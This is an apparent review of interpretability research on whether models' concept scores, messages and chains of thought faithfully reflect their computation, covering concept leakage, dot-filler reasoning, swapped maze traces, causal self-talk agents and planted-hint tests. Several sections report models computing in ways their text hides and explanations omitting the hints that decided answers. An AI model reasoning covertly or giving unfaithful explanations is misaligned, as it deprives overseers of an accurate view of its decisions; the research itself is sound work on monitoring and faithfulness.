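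In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) checked whether the scores stand for the concepts on their labels. Their models graded the severity of osteoarthritis from ten clinical concepts, using a set of 36,369 X-rays. They reduced the bottleneck to one concept at a time and compared each model with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. If the score contained only the concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle. When both parts of the network were trained together, the model's typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while the oracle's was between 0.59 and 0.80. The score therefore contained far more information about the grade than the concept did.

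Researchers call this concept leakage. Training the two parts together encourages it, because any useful extra information in the first part's score improves the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues thought that separate training might solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the first part is trained without any information about the final task. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit was a four and that it was a five. Then they froze that network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Since no image showed a four or a five, the true concept values were useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

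This is possible because a probability can take many values. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and if the image isn't a four, that distance gives some information about which digit it is. Similarly, a delivery robot could report "I am 83% sure that the parcel is in the blue room" when a door is shut, and change the figure to 84% when the door is open. A listener would hear two nearly identical reports about a parcel, while the robot's policy could use the last digit to detect whether the door is open.

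Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the obvious repairs don't fully stop leakage. In an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, they gave a model labelled slots for only two. It ranked positive cases above negative ones 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network given the true values of those two concepts. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't help, because the slot did not reliably represent it. Removing correlations between the concept scores didn't stop the leakage either. Even rounding scores to yes or no doesn't fully prevent it, since a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an image than one might expect.

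*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives definitions that apply to all these cases. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the representation carries more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. Leakage between concepts occurs when the representation of one concept carries more information about another than the first concept's true value does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) turns the same distinction into two scores for comparing models.

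Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each concept in a bird-identification model, and found that "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often have similar maps, so a user who saw only one map could wrongly conclude that the concept depended on the right part of the image.

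This evidence is weaker than the X-ray result. Margeloiu and colleagues concede that existing heat-map methods may be unsuited to this task. The bird dataset also gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, whether or not the feature is visible, so training encourages a network to infer the wing labels from the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that results from such data may make these models seem incapable of something they could learn from labels for individual images. The X-rays had individual labels, so this objection doesn't apply to the leakage found there.

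### How words can drift

Leakage adds something to what a term stands for, but training can also replace what it stands for, which researchers call language drift. Suppose one robot tells another in English where a parcel is, the other fetches it, and training rewards both when the parcel arrives. If the speaker starts to say "red" for the green room and the listener adapts, both robots still get the reward, so training does not correct the change. The conversation may look the same as before because the robots still speak in English sentences.

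Further training on ordinary English text would keep the sentences grammatical, but it wouldn't necessarily restore their meaning, since "the parcel is in the red room" is good English wherever the parcel is. Restoring the meaning requires training that pairs sentences with the situations they describe. An agent that writes notes to itself is both speaker and listener, so the meanings of its words can drift in the same way. A later section describes a related worry about language-model agents, which is that their explanations can change with the wording of a tool.

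### Dots in place of reasoning

A language model's chain of thought consists of tokens, the words or fragments that the model reads and writes one at a time. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same sequence as an English reader interprets it. The tokens help the model by carrying the state of its computation from one step to the next, and they can do this whether or not that state matches the text's English meaning.

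In the extreme case, the tokens have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small language model of 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of number tuples and has to decide whether any three of them add up to a number ending in zero in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

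With twelve tuples of three digits each, models that had to answer immediately reached 66%, which is close to guessing. Models that could first produce a row of dots reached 100%. The dots gave the network extra positions at which to compute. At each dot it can add one pair of tuples, and a later layer can check whether some third tuple completes the pair. To confirm that the dots mattered, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number.

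The models did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of their training examples had written-out sums instead of dots, and each sum could be computed independently of the others. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle, no better than without dots. Models whose written examples had later steps that depended on earlier ones also failed to benefit from dots in nearly every run. Commercial models at the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on standard question-answering and mathematics tests.

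*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some large models now benefit from filler between the question and the answer without special training for it. With filler, DeepSeek V3 went from 54% to about 72% on questions such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2 also improved, but Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

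Brauer and colleagues then translated the activations above each dot into the tokens they most resembled, removed what was common to all questions, and gave the 50 leading candidates to another language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, in 82–94% of cases. To test whether the original model used what was stored there, they took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to be looked up and copied the stored state at the dots from one question to the other. The answer that fitted the copied state rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer.

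So a reader who sees only the dots learns nothing, because the text doesn't contain the meaning, but an engineer with access to the network can often recover what it was computing. A model that writes an irrelevant paragraph in place of the dots might compute in the same hidden way, and its readers would be worse off, because they would think they had seen its reasoning.

Pfau and colleagues explain that filler tokens, such as dots, help only with work that the network can do in parallel. When a problem requires a long series of dependent steps, the tokens have to carry results forward, as they can in a written chain of thought, so identical dots are not enough. The tokens still need not express those results in ordinary English.

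### Search traces for the wrong maze

It is hard to check whether a natural-language chain of thought means what it says, because English is ambiguous and nobody has a full record of what the model learned from. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided both problems by training models from scratch on mazes. Each model had about 380 million parameters and saw 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a route, it had to write out a trace of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Every line of the trace records that the algorithm has added a cell to its list to explore or finished with one. A program can therefore check whether each step is legal in that maze and whether the trace leads to the route the model gives.

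In the decisive comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on swapped traces, keeping every maze and its correct route but attaching the trace from another maze. The traces still looked like A*, but they described walls and cells unrelated to the problem. On mazes of the type used in training, models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, models trained on swapped traces 83.3%, and models trained on routes alone 10.0%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given.

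Models trained on swapped traces sometimes did much better on unfamiliar mazes. Among models trained on open, cave-like mazes, the swapped version solved 95.4% of mazes from a different cave generator, compared with 62.1% for the version with correct traces. Mixing the two kinds was worse than using either alone, at least up to a point. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The swapped traces may work like the dots, giving the network room to compute while the words describe something else, although the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the models.

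On familiar mazes, models trained on correct traces wrote a valid trace for 97.7% of the mazes they solved. In a separate experiment with mazes that required longer searches than any in training, the model solved only 16.2%, and barely half of those solutions had a valid trace. The check is strict, since a single illegal step invalidates the whole trace even if the route is correct. The result still shows that a correct answer is weak evidence for a correct trace, particularly when the problem is hard.

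Further training can widen the gap between correct solutions and valid traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes, the cave-trained model with correct traces went from solving 56.2% of its mazes to 89.1%, while the share of those solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One would expect this if the reward did not depend on whether the traces accurately described the search.

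These are small models with an artificial vocabulary, and the experiment shows only that some useful traces are meaningless, not that all of them are. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from written arithmetic has little effect on accuracy, and concludes that the text mainly stores intermediate results. A reader might be justified in trusting the numbers in such a chain, but not in reading much into connecting words such as "therefore".

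### How researchers test for meaning

The most direct test compares the agent's words with labels from the environment. A simulator records which room holds the parcel, so an experimenter can count how often the robot names the right one. This test is easy to run and objective, but it checks the words against the environment and not against the agent's computation, which may be tracking something else. If the room with the parcel always has an open door, the robot's sentence will match the label every time, even if it depends only on the door.

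Researchers usually find out whether readers understand the terms by asking people. The game-playing agent HEX-RL stores facts about the game as a graph of short statements, such as that the egg is in the nest, and explains an action by citing the facts its network weighted most heavily. Peng and colleagues asked 40 participants, mostly unfamiliar with the games, to compare these explanations with ones built from phrases in the game's own text. Participants said which made them more confident in the agent's choice, which sounded more like human thinking, and which helped them understand why the agent had acted. A majority preferred the graph-based explanations on all three questions.

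The answers to the three questions were also closely correlated. The rank correlation between sounding human and being understandable was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Participants may have been giving one general impression three times. They could judge whether the sentences were clear, but not whether "egg is interactable" stood for anything that led the agent to take the egg. Peng and colleagues rely on the network's attention weights to make that connection, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes strong evidence that such weights do not generally give a faithful picture of how a model decides.

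Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose a more careful check. Their concern is with heat maps and similar explanations made of numbers, where people tend to see what they expect. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of fat in a liver scan may assume that the model has learned about fatty liver disease. Cinà and colleagues ask the doctor to state that reading as a hypothesis, θ, and then compare two sets of cases:

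{x : d(e(x), e₀) ≤ ε} and {x : x satisfies θ}.

The set on the left contains every case whose explanation e(x) is within a distance ε of the original explanation, e₀. The set on the right contains every case that fits the hypothesis, such as every scan that shows a fatty liver. If the explanation means what the doctor thinks, the two sets should match. Precision and recall measure how closely they do. Precision is the share of similar explanations that come from cases fitting the hypothesis, and recall is the share of cases fitting the hypothesis that produce a similar explanation.

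The method works for sentences too. Suppose the parcel is in the blue room on 120 mornings, and the robot says "the parcel is in the blue room" on 100 mornings and is right on 90 of them. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. The robot is seldom wrong when it says the parcel is there, but it often fails to mention a parcel that is there, so an engineer might look for what the 30 missed mornings have in common. Perhaps the robot's sentence means something closer to "the parcel is in the blue room and the lights are on".

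Semantic match, like environmental labels, can't distinguish two features that always occur together. Both proportions would look as good for "door" as for "parcel" unless the experimenter included cases where one appears without the other. To show that the word stands for something in the computation, the experimenter also has to intervene on the agent's internal state.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

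If a network must use concepts that people understand, it may lose whatever those concepts cannot express. Espinosa Zarlenga states the condition for avoiding this loss as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts are known, the input adds almost no information about the answer. Lists of concepts rarely satisfy this condition. A model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless its other concepts also carry information about scales. He therefore argues that some of this leakage is benign, and that a suitable training objective can keep such models accurate while still letting users correct their concepts.

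This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as classifiers, but a weaker defence of their explanations. If information about scales reaches the decision inside the score for "has a tail", someone who reads the scores will misunderstand why the model predicted "reptile". Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. That is true, but a model that doesn't leak at least uses the concepts it names in the sense the reader understands, and its failures show that something is missing from the list.

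The X-ray results suggest that preventing leakage increases error less when the vocabulary is more complete. With one concept, the models that Margeloiu and colleagues trained in separate parts had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, compared with 0.44 to 0.50 for the leaky models. With all ten concepts, the errors were 0.44 and 0.42 respectively, so leaking gave almost no advantage.

Agents with readable internal states have also performed competitively. Across nine text games, HEX-RL averaged 28.2% of the maximum score. The best competing agent, which also stored facts in a graph but could not explain its actions in the same detail, averaged 30.8%, and an agent with no graph averaged 22.6%. A readable memory seems to have helped in these games, perhaps because the puzzles are about locations and possessions. Roy and colleagues also found that all their agents earned similarly high rewards.

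The maze experiments are the strongest evidence on the other side, because models with meaningless traces did at least as well as the others and sometimes far better. But Valmeekam and colleagues tested only one kind of meaningful trace, a step-by-step record of an algorithm designed for ordinary computers, and a different readable trace might have suited the network better. Unreadable tokens also don't always help. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, replacing written numbers with special tokens that had no fixed meaning improved accuracy at multiplying large numbers but reduced it on problems where each token had to store a larger value.

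Where a readable vocabulary falls short, a designer can extend it or add a separate channel for everything it leaves out. Some concept bottleneck models already have one, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding it doesn't by itself stop the labelled concepts from carrying other information. If training could keep the two separate, an engineer could switch off the extra channel and count how many decisions changed. The delivery robot's owner would then know how many trips depended on something the robot has no word for.

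## Causal self-talk, an agent trained to meet both criteria

A robot could have a complete and readable vocabulary and still make its decisions without using it. Roy and colleagues tried to build an agent whose messages have ordinary meanings and also influence where it goes. Their method, causal self-talk (CST), trains an agent to send itself messages about where objects are. During training, the agent sometimes loses its recent memories and has to rely on its last message.

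### The five requirements

Roy and colleagues began by observing that most people who build neural networks don't use explanation techniques, because each technique has drawbacks. The table shows how they rate existing approaches on the five requirements, which they call grounding, flexibility, minimal interference, scalability and faithfulness.

| Approach | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
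| Using the network's own numbers as the explanation | Faithfulness, scalability, no interference | Grounding and flexibility |
| Scoring how much each input feature contributed | Little interference, usually scalability | Flexibility, and in some cases faithfulness |
| Building readable steps into the network | Grounding and faithfulness | Minimal interference, and some flexibility and scalability |
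| Taking a trained network apart by hand | No interference, at best faithfulness | Scalability, grounding and flexibility |
| Training a decoder to translate the internal state | Grounding, flexibility, scalability, little interference | Faithfulness |

The third row is too favourable to concept bottleneck models, which Roy and colleagues count as grounded and faithful by design. The leakage that Margeloiu and colleagues found in the X-ray models shows that a labelled score can carry much more information than its label describes.

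Roy and colleagues argue from these trade-offs for a self-model, a readable description that the agent learns to produce alongside its actions. The description has to be separate from the network's own numbers, because forcing those into readable form would interfere with the network. Nobody can write the description by hand for a large network, so the agent has to learn it. People can test it by intervention only if changing it produces a matching change in the agent. The agent has to learn that link too, and the most direct way to achieve this is to feed the description back in as an input.

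### Information that is present but not used

The construction starts from an ordinary agent with a decoder attached. Roy and colleagues write m for the agent's internal state, or memory, and reserve z for its message. With x for the observation, f for the state-update function and h for the policy function, which here gives a probability for each possible action, the agent follows the standard formulation:

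mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ), πₜ = h(mₜ).

The decoder, g, turns the same memory into a probability distribution q over possible messages, from which the agent draws its message zₜ. Training compares the messages with targets whose meaning people already know, such as the true location of a parcel.

A decoder's accuracy depends only on g and the memory, not on the policy h, so a decoder can show whether information is present in the memory but not whether the agent uses it.

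*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem in more recent work on language models. The researchers studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small text grid containing a key, a locked door and a goal. In three failures described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to go that way. The researchers also found a site in the network from which a trained readout could predict how decided the model was between its four possible moves (rank correlation 0.77). But when they pushed the activations there towards a particular move, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random push of equal size.

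Okcu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the information is unused, since a different edit might have worked. The comparison is also inexact, because they could read how decided the model was at that site, but they tried to change which move it preferred. The wall failures are a more direct example of information that a model can report but doesn't act on, though there are only three and the reports came from separate queries.

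### Why feeding the message back is not enough

The obvious repair is to give the message to the agent along with its next observation, so that the state update becomes

mₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₜ).

Roy and colleagues call this a re-routed decoder. It hardly helps, because the decoder computes zₜ from mₜ, and the state update still receives mₜ directly.

Reading the message can even be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the memory supports 90% confidence in the blue room and 10% in the green room, and the decoder samples its message from those probabilities. One message in ten will then name the green room. The memory still contains the better estimate, so training does not push f to depend on the noisier message.

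Roy and colleagues compare the arrangement to a conversation in which the speaker and the listener are the same and know the same things. They borrow the term "inner speech" from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) also uses the term, for agents that imitate varied human behaviour. In its design, one function turns the observed state into a representation of speech, and the policy receives both that representation and the state. The speech could be redundant here too, since the policy already has the state it was made from.

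### Restoring an earlier memory

To give the message some value, the listener has to know less than the speaker. Earlier versions of the agent are convenient listeners, because training has already recorded their memories. CST takes the memory mₛ from some earlier time s in the same episode, puts it in place of mₜ, and combines it with the current message and the new observation:

m̃ₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₛ), π̃ₜ₊₁ = h(m̃ₜ₊₁).

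The tildes mark the agent's memory and policy after the swap. Suppose the delivery robot sees a parcel in the blue room at nine and writes "the parcel is in the blue room" at three. The swap might restore its eight o'clock memory, which contains nothing about the parcel, and pair it with the three o'clock message and camera view. The robot can then go straight to the blue room if it uses the message. Otherwise, it has to search.

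An episode of 5,000 steps can provide about 12.5 million training pairs, each made up of a message and an earlier memory. Roy and colleagues suggest that in some settings the memories could also come from other episodes. In their experiments they used only the memory from the start of the episode, m₀, which leaves one pair for each step. This simplest version amounts to occasionally erasing the agent's whole memory.

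### Three training objectives

The swap doesn't determine what the agent should do afterwards. Roy and colleagues tried three answers, each with its own training objective.

In CST-RL (for reinforcement learning), the agent should earn as much reward as it can. The swap happens while the agent is acting, and the agent then has to carry on with the restored memory and the message. The objective is the usual one of maximising expected discounted reward,

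E[ Σₖ₌₁ γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ ],

where rₜ₊ₖ is the reward k steps after the swap and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. At every step there was a 3% chance of a swap, so one happened about every 33 steps, or 150 times in an episode. The drawback is cost, because the agent has to spend part of its training acting in this confused condition.

CST-MR (memory reconstruction) asks the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had without the swap. It adds the squared distance between the two memories to the quantity that training minimises:

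L_MR = ‖m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖².

The agent never has to act on the restored memory, since the calculation can use recordings of past episodes. But the objective is very hard to meet. The memory module in these agents had 512 units, which store whatever the agent has accumulated, relevant or not. The most detailed message named a room for each of four objects. That message and a single new observation can't determine the values of hundreds of units, except where those values depend on little else.

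In CST-PD (policy distillation), the agent with the restored memory should behave as it would have behaved with its memory intact. The added term is

L_PD = Σₖ₌₁ γ(k) · D_KL(πₜ₊ₖ ‖ π̃ₜ₊ₖ).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and γ(k) is the weight given to the k-th step. Suppose an intact robot would head for the blue room with probability 90% and the green room with 10%, while the robot with the restored memory is undecided at 50% each. The divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the two policies matched. Training can again use recordings, and the two memories can differ as long as they lead to the same actions. Roy and colleagues divided each recording into blocks averaging about 33 steps and compared the policies up to the end of the current block, weighting every step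 equally.

### The DaxDucks task

Roy and colleagues tested these agents on a task called DaxDucks, set in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. A duck stands in each outer room. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four made-up tags, "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." To learn a duck's tag, the agent must enter the room and look straight at the duck, which makes a line of text appear with the tag.

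Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent gets a reward if the duck has the right tag. The agent then reappears in the central room with a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their tags from one trial to the next, but with probability 0.1 the simulator shuffles the tags without warning. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, however many trials the agent completes.

Memory helps in this task. An agent that remembers only which rooms it has checked needs to visit 2.5 rooms on average to find the right duck, compared with one room for an agent that knows where the duck is. The average is 2.5 because the duck is equally likely to be in the first, second, third or fourth room the first agent tries. The simulator always has the true locations, so it can supply the targets for training the messages.

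The messages came in two forms. A one-hot message (a list of 0s with a single 1 marking the choice) specified a room for each of the four tags. A language message was a sentence like "The gavagai is in the blue room" and covered only the tag in the current instruction.

### How the agents scored

Correlational faithfulness is the agreement between message and behaviour when nobody interferes. To measure it, Roy and colleagues looked at the moments when the agent was in the central room. They recorded the probability the decoder gave to the target duck being in the room the agent visited next, regardless of whether the duck was really there. For language messages, they calculated the decoder's probability of producing each of the four possible sentences and scaled the results to add up to one.

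Even a perfectly honest agent would score below 100% on this measure. If it knows where the gavagai was in the last trial, the chance that the gavagai is still there is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%, because a reshuffle might leave the tag where it was. An accurate decoder should report that figure even if the agent goes to the room every time. If the agent finds another duck there and has to search the other three rooms, an accurate decoder would give each a probability of one third. The next visit would then score 33%, so a sensible search would count as a partial mismatch.

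To measure causal faithfulness, they replaced the message at the start of each trial with one that placed the instructed tag in a randomly chosen room, and recorded how often the agent went to that room next.

Roy and colleagues plotted the averages from five to ten training runs per method. With one-hot messages, all the agents had similar correlational faithfulness, whether or not they used CST. The ordinary decoder's causal faithfulness could only be at chance (25% with four rooms). The re-routed decoder's was higher by an amount that Roy and colleagues call "relatively tiny". All three versions of CST raised it substantially. This comparison is the best evidence for CST, because anyone who judged the agents by whether their messages matched their movements would have seen little difference between them.

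Language messages gave weaker results. CST-RL still produced the largest gain in causal faithfulness and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either stopped the agent from learning the task properly or had no useful effect. Roy and colleagues suggest that one-hot messages may have done better because they cover all four tags. This is plausible because a one-hot message remains useful after the next instruction arrives, while a sentence about the gavagai helps little once the agent has to find a plork. An agent that forgets everything therefore gains less from reading the sentence, so training does less to reinforce reading it.

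The last experiment tested whether true messages could help the agent. Roy and colleagues shuffled the tags on every trial, so the agent's memory of their locations was useless, and inserted a message with the correct location at the start of each trial. They compared the agent's reward with what it earned without such messages, both when the tags changed on every trial and when they never changed. They conclude that people can guide a CST agent with these messages, an ability they call semantic control. CST-RL was again the most effective version.

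### What happens when the memory is intact

Whenever Roy and colleagues overwrote a message, they also had to reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode. The quantity they measured was therefore

P(r = z′ | do(z := z′), do(m := m₀)),

the probability of a visit to the named room r = z′ after two interventions, one on the message and one on the memory. Their definition of causal faithfulness mentions only the first.

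The difference matters because an agent could get a perfect score by following the message when its memory is blank and following its memory the rest of the time. Training encourages this. Every reset restores the same state, m₀, which should be easy for a network to recognise. Between resets the message repeats what the memory contains, as in the re-routed decoder, so the agent gains nothing by reading it and may ignore its own messages most of the time.

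Such an agent's messages could still have explanatory faithfulness, but people could no longer use the check that Roy and colleagues wanted most, which is to overwrite a message while the agent is running. The reset lets the experimenter see what the agent does with a message when it has nothing else to rely on.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the reset is a limitation, as is the need for the message to contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour. Including everything was realistic for ducks in four rooms. But a delivery robot that lost its memory every time someone corrected its beliefs about a parcel would also forget who had ordered the parcel and which other errands were half finished. They think restoring memories from later in the episode could solve both problems. A robot with its ten o'clock memory might believe that the parcel is in the blue room and receive a three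 o'clock message that it is in the green one. To do well, the robot would have to update that belief and keep the rest. An experimenter could then overwrite messages without erasing the robot's memory.

Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or a direct replication of CST. The closest parallel in language models is the work of Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They train a model to write its reasoning after reading a question, then remove the question and make the model answer from the reasoning alone. The reward is

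R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′),

where π is the model in training, and π′ and reasoning′ come from a frozen copy of the original model. The reward is high when the new reasoning makes the correct answer more probable than the old reasoning did. Here the loss of memory is permanent, so there is no intact condition in which the model could go back to ignoring what it wrote.

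The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks. Across five sets of questions, the models that had to answer from their reasoning alone averaged 66.6%, compared with 70.2% for models that could still see the question. The gap was larger on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the restricted models scored 55.5% and the others 68.7%. When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning, accuracy usually fell more for the restricted models. The drop was 25 percentage points larger than for the unrestricted models on a set of science questions, but slightly smaller on arithmetic.

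Viteri and colleagues say that their constraint makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer but doesn't guarantee that it mirrors the model's computation. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that leads to it, although they consider this unlikely. The same limit applies to CST, because the reset experiments show only that a message is sufficient to direct an agent with a blank memory.

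Okcu and colleagues altered a language model's reasoning while leaving its other information in place. They combined the description of the grid from one decision with the beginning of the model's reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much was transplanted, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made in that grid. So a written message can override information that is still in the model's input. Because this was a language model with no CST training, the result can't establish what the DaxDucks agents would do, but it does show that the missing experiment is feasible.

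### Reporting beliefs or obeying messages

Every language message concerned the duck that the agent was looking for, so overwriting one can't easily show whether the agent adopts a belief or obeys an order. An agent could ignore the word "gavagai", go to whichever room the sentence names, and do just as well.

One-hot messages are harder to follow in that way. They name a room for each of the four tags, so after a reset the agent has to combine the message with its instruction to choose an entry. The same message leads to different rooms depending on the agent's goal, which is closer to how a belief works. A simple extension of the experiment would change only the location of a tag that the agent isn't looking for. If the agent is using the message as a belief, it should carry on as before, then go to the new room when it is later instructed to find that tag.

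CST-RL trains the agent to write the message that earns the most reward for an agent without memories, and this message may be good advice rather than an accurate report. Suppose a robot knows the parcel is in the green room but always checks the blue room first, out of habit from early training. If it lost its memories, the most useful message to have would be "the parcel is in the green room." A listener would expect the robot to go to the green room first, but it would go to the blue one. Roy and colleagues recognise that faithful messages and high rewards went together closely in DaxDucks but may not elsewhere.

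They argue that CST-PD has the advantage of not depending on this coincidence. Its objective is for the forgetful agent to do what the intact agent would have done, even when that would have been a mistake. The ideal message for the robot with the bad habit would therefore send its forgetful self to the blue room first. They describe faithfulness as "targeted by design" in this version, and add that training on recordings is less likely to disturb the agent's normal behaviour.

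This is a good argument for the objective, but the experiments give it only limited support. CST-PD was less effective than CST-RL, though Roy and colleagues suggest that better techniques for imitating behaviour might narrow the gap. CST-PD also conflicts somewhat with how they gave the messages meaning, because they trained every message to match the ducks' true locations, which leaves little room for it to describe a habit. The robot can't tell its forgetful self to check the blue room first if it may only say where the parcel is. CST-PD can teach the agent to respond to such messages as its intact self would have behaved, but it can't make them mention causes that their vocabulary can't express.

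Language models can obey text that doesn't match their situation, so obedience should be treated with caution as evidence of accurate reporting. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave two models a description of an event with a field containing the information that should decide their action. With the correct field, both chose the correct action every time. When Jia replaced it with a field from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed the wrong field in 95.8% of cases and qwen3-max in 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event reduced both rates to 3.3%. The fields contained codes for the actions, so following them was close to obeying an instruction.

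How firmly a model has settled on an action also affects whether changing its reasoning changes that action. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to their model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its original move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested one. At 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A causal-faithfulness score from such a test would partly measure how suggestible the model was, so two agents with equally accurate reports could get very different scores.

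### What the messages left out

CST messages described where the ducks were and, like the delivery robot's sentence about the parcel, left out goals and plans. When the agent doesn't know where the gavagai is and picks a room to search, the message can't explain why it chose that room. Roy and colleagues say a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also need the agent's goals, plans and model of the world, and they expect the method could include these, given suitable training data.

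Getting labelled data may be the harder part. A simulator can label every message about a duck with the duck's true location, but a robot in a real office would need someone to record where the parcels were. Roy and colleagues leave open how well the method works with few labels, or in situations where the agent never had any. Using true locations as targets also creates a subtler problem, because they are facts about the building rather than the agent. The decoder learns to give the best estimate the memory allows. If the policy uses a cruder estimate, the message will reflect more information than the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

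Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained agents whose messages did include plans. Their agents moved through a maze of nine rooms to carry out instructions such as fetching a box or opening a door. At each step, one part of the network wrote a short thought and another part chose an action, using the thought together with the instruction and everything the agent had observed. The thoughts in the training data came from a hand-written program that solves the mazes. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal steps into phrases such as "open red door to explore", which gives a purpose as well as an action, and collected a million examples. Training minimised

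−α log π(thought | instruction, observations, earlier thoughts) − log π(action | instruction, observations, thought),

summed over all the steps, with α set to 2 so that errors in the thoughts counted double.

Agents trained on both thoughts and actions learned much faster than agents trained on actions alone. They also outperformed agents with nearly the same network but no thoughts to imitate. Hu and Clune claim that people can steer such an agent by correcting its thoughts and can stop it before it carries out an unsafe plan. The design has no memory reset, but early in training the agent receives the solver's thoughts instead of its own. Those thoughts contain plans that the agent hasn't yet learned to make, so it has a reason to use them, much as a CST agent with a blank memory does.

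However, the plans used to train the messages are the solver's. An agent that learns to write "open red door to explore" has learned what the solver would have been doing at that point, but its own action may or may not have the same purpose. An agent that learned from rewards alone would have no solver to copy, and so no record of the solver's plans to train its messages on.

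## Tests that change the input and check what the explanation mentions

Researchers seldom have a record of a language model's actual reasons to compare with its explanations, so they create a reason themselves by adding something to the input. If the model's decision changes, they check whether its explanation mentions the addition. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models that people can only query.

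### One controlled difference

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to say why. It answers "to be helpful". The experimenter then changes the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model answers "to take credit". Many features of the model's training may have contributed to both answers, but the experimenter doesn't need to know them, because the two inputs differ only in the word "secretly". An explanation of the second answer should therefore mention the secrecy, and one that still describes a generous colleague has left out the deciding factor.

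This method tests explanatory faithfulness, so it applies equally to explanations a model writes before and after its answer. Because answers can vary from run to run, experimenters usually make the model always choose its most probable next word, or sample many answers to each version of the input.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to language models' inputs, for example by attributing one of the possible answers to an expert. The models' answers moved towards the bias, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the approach to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25%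 of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

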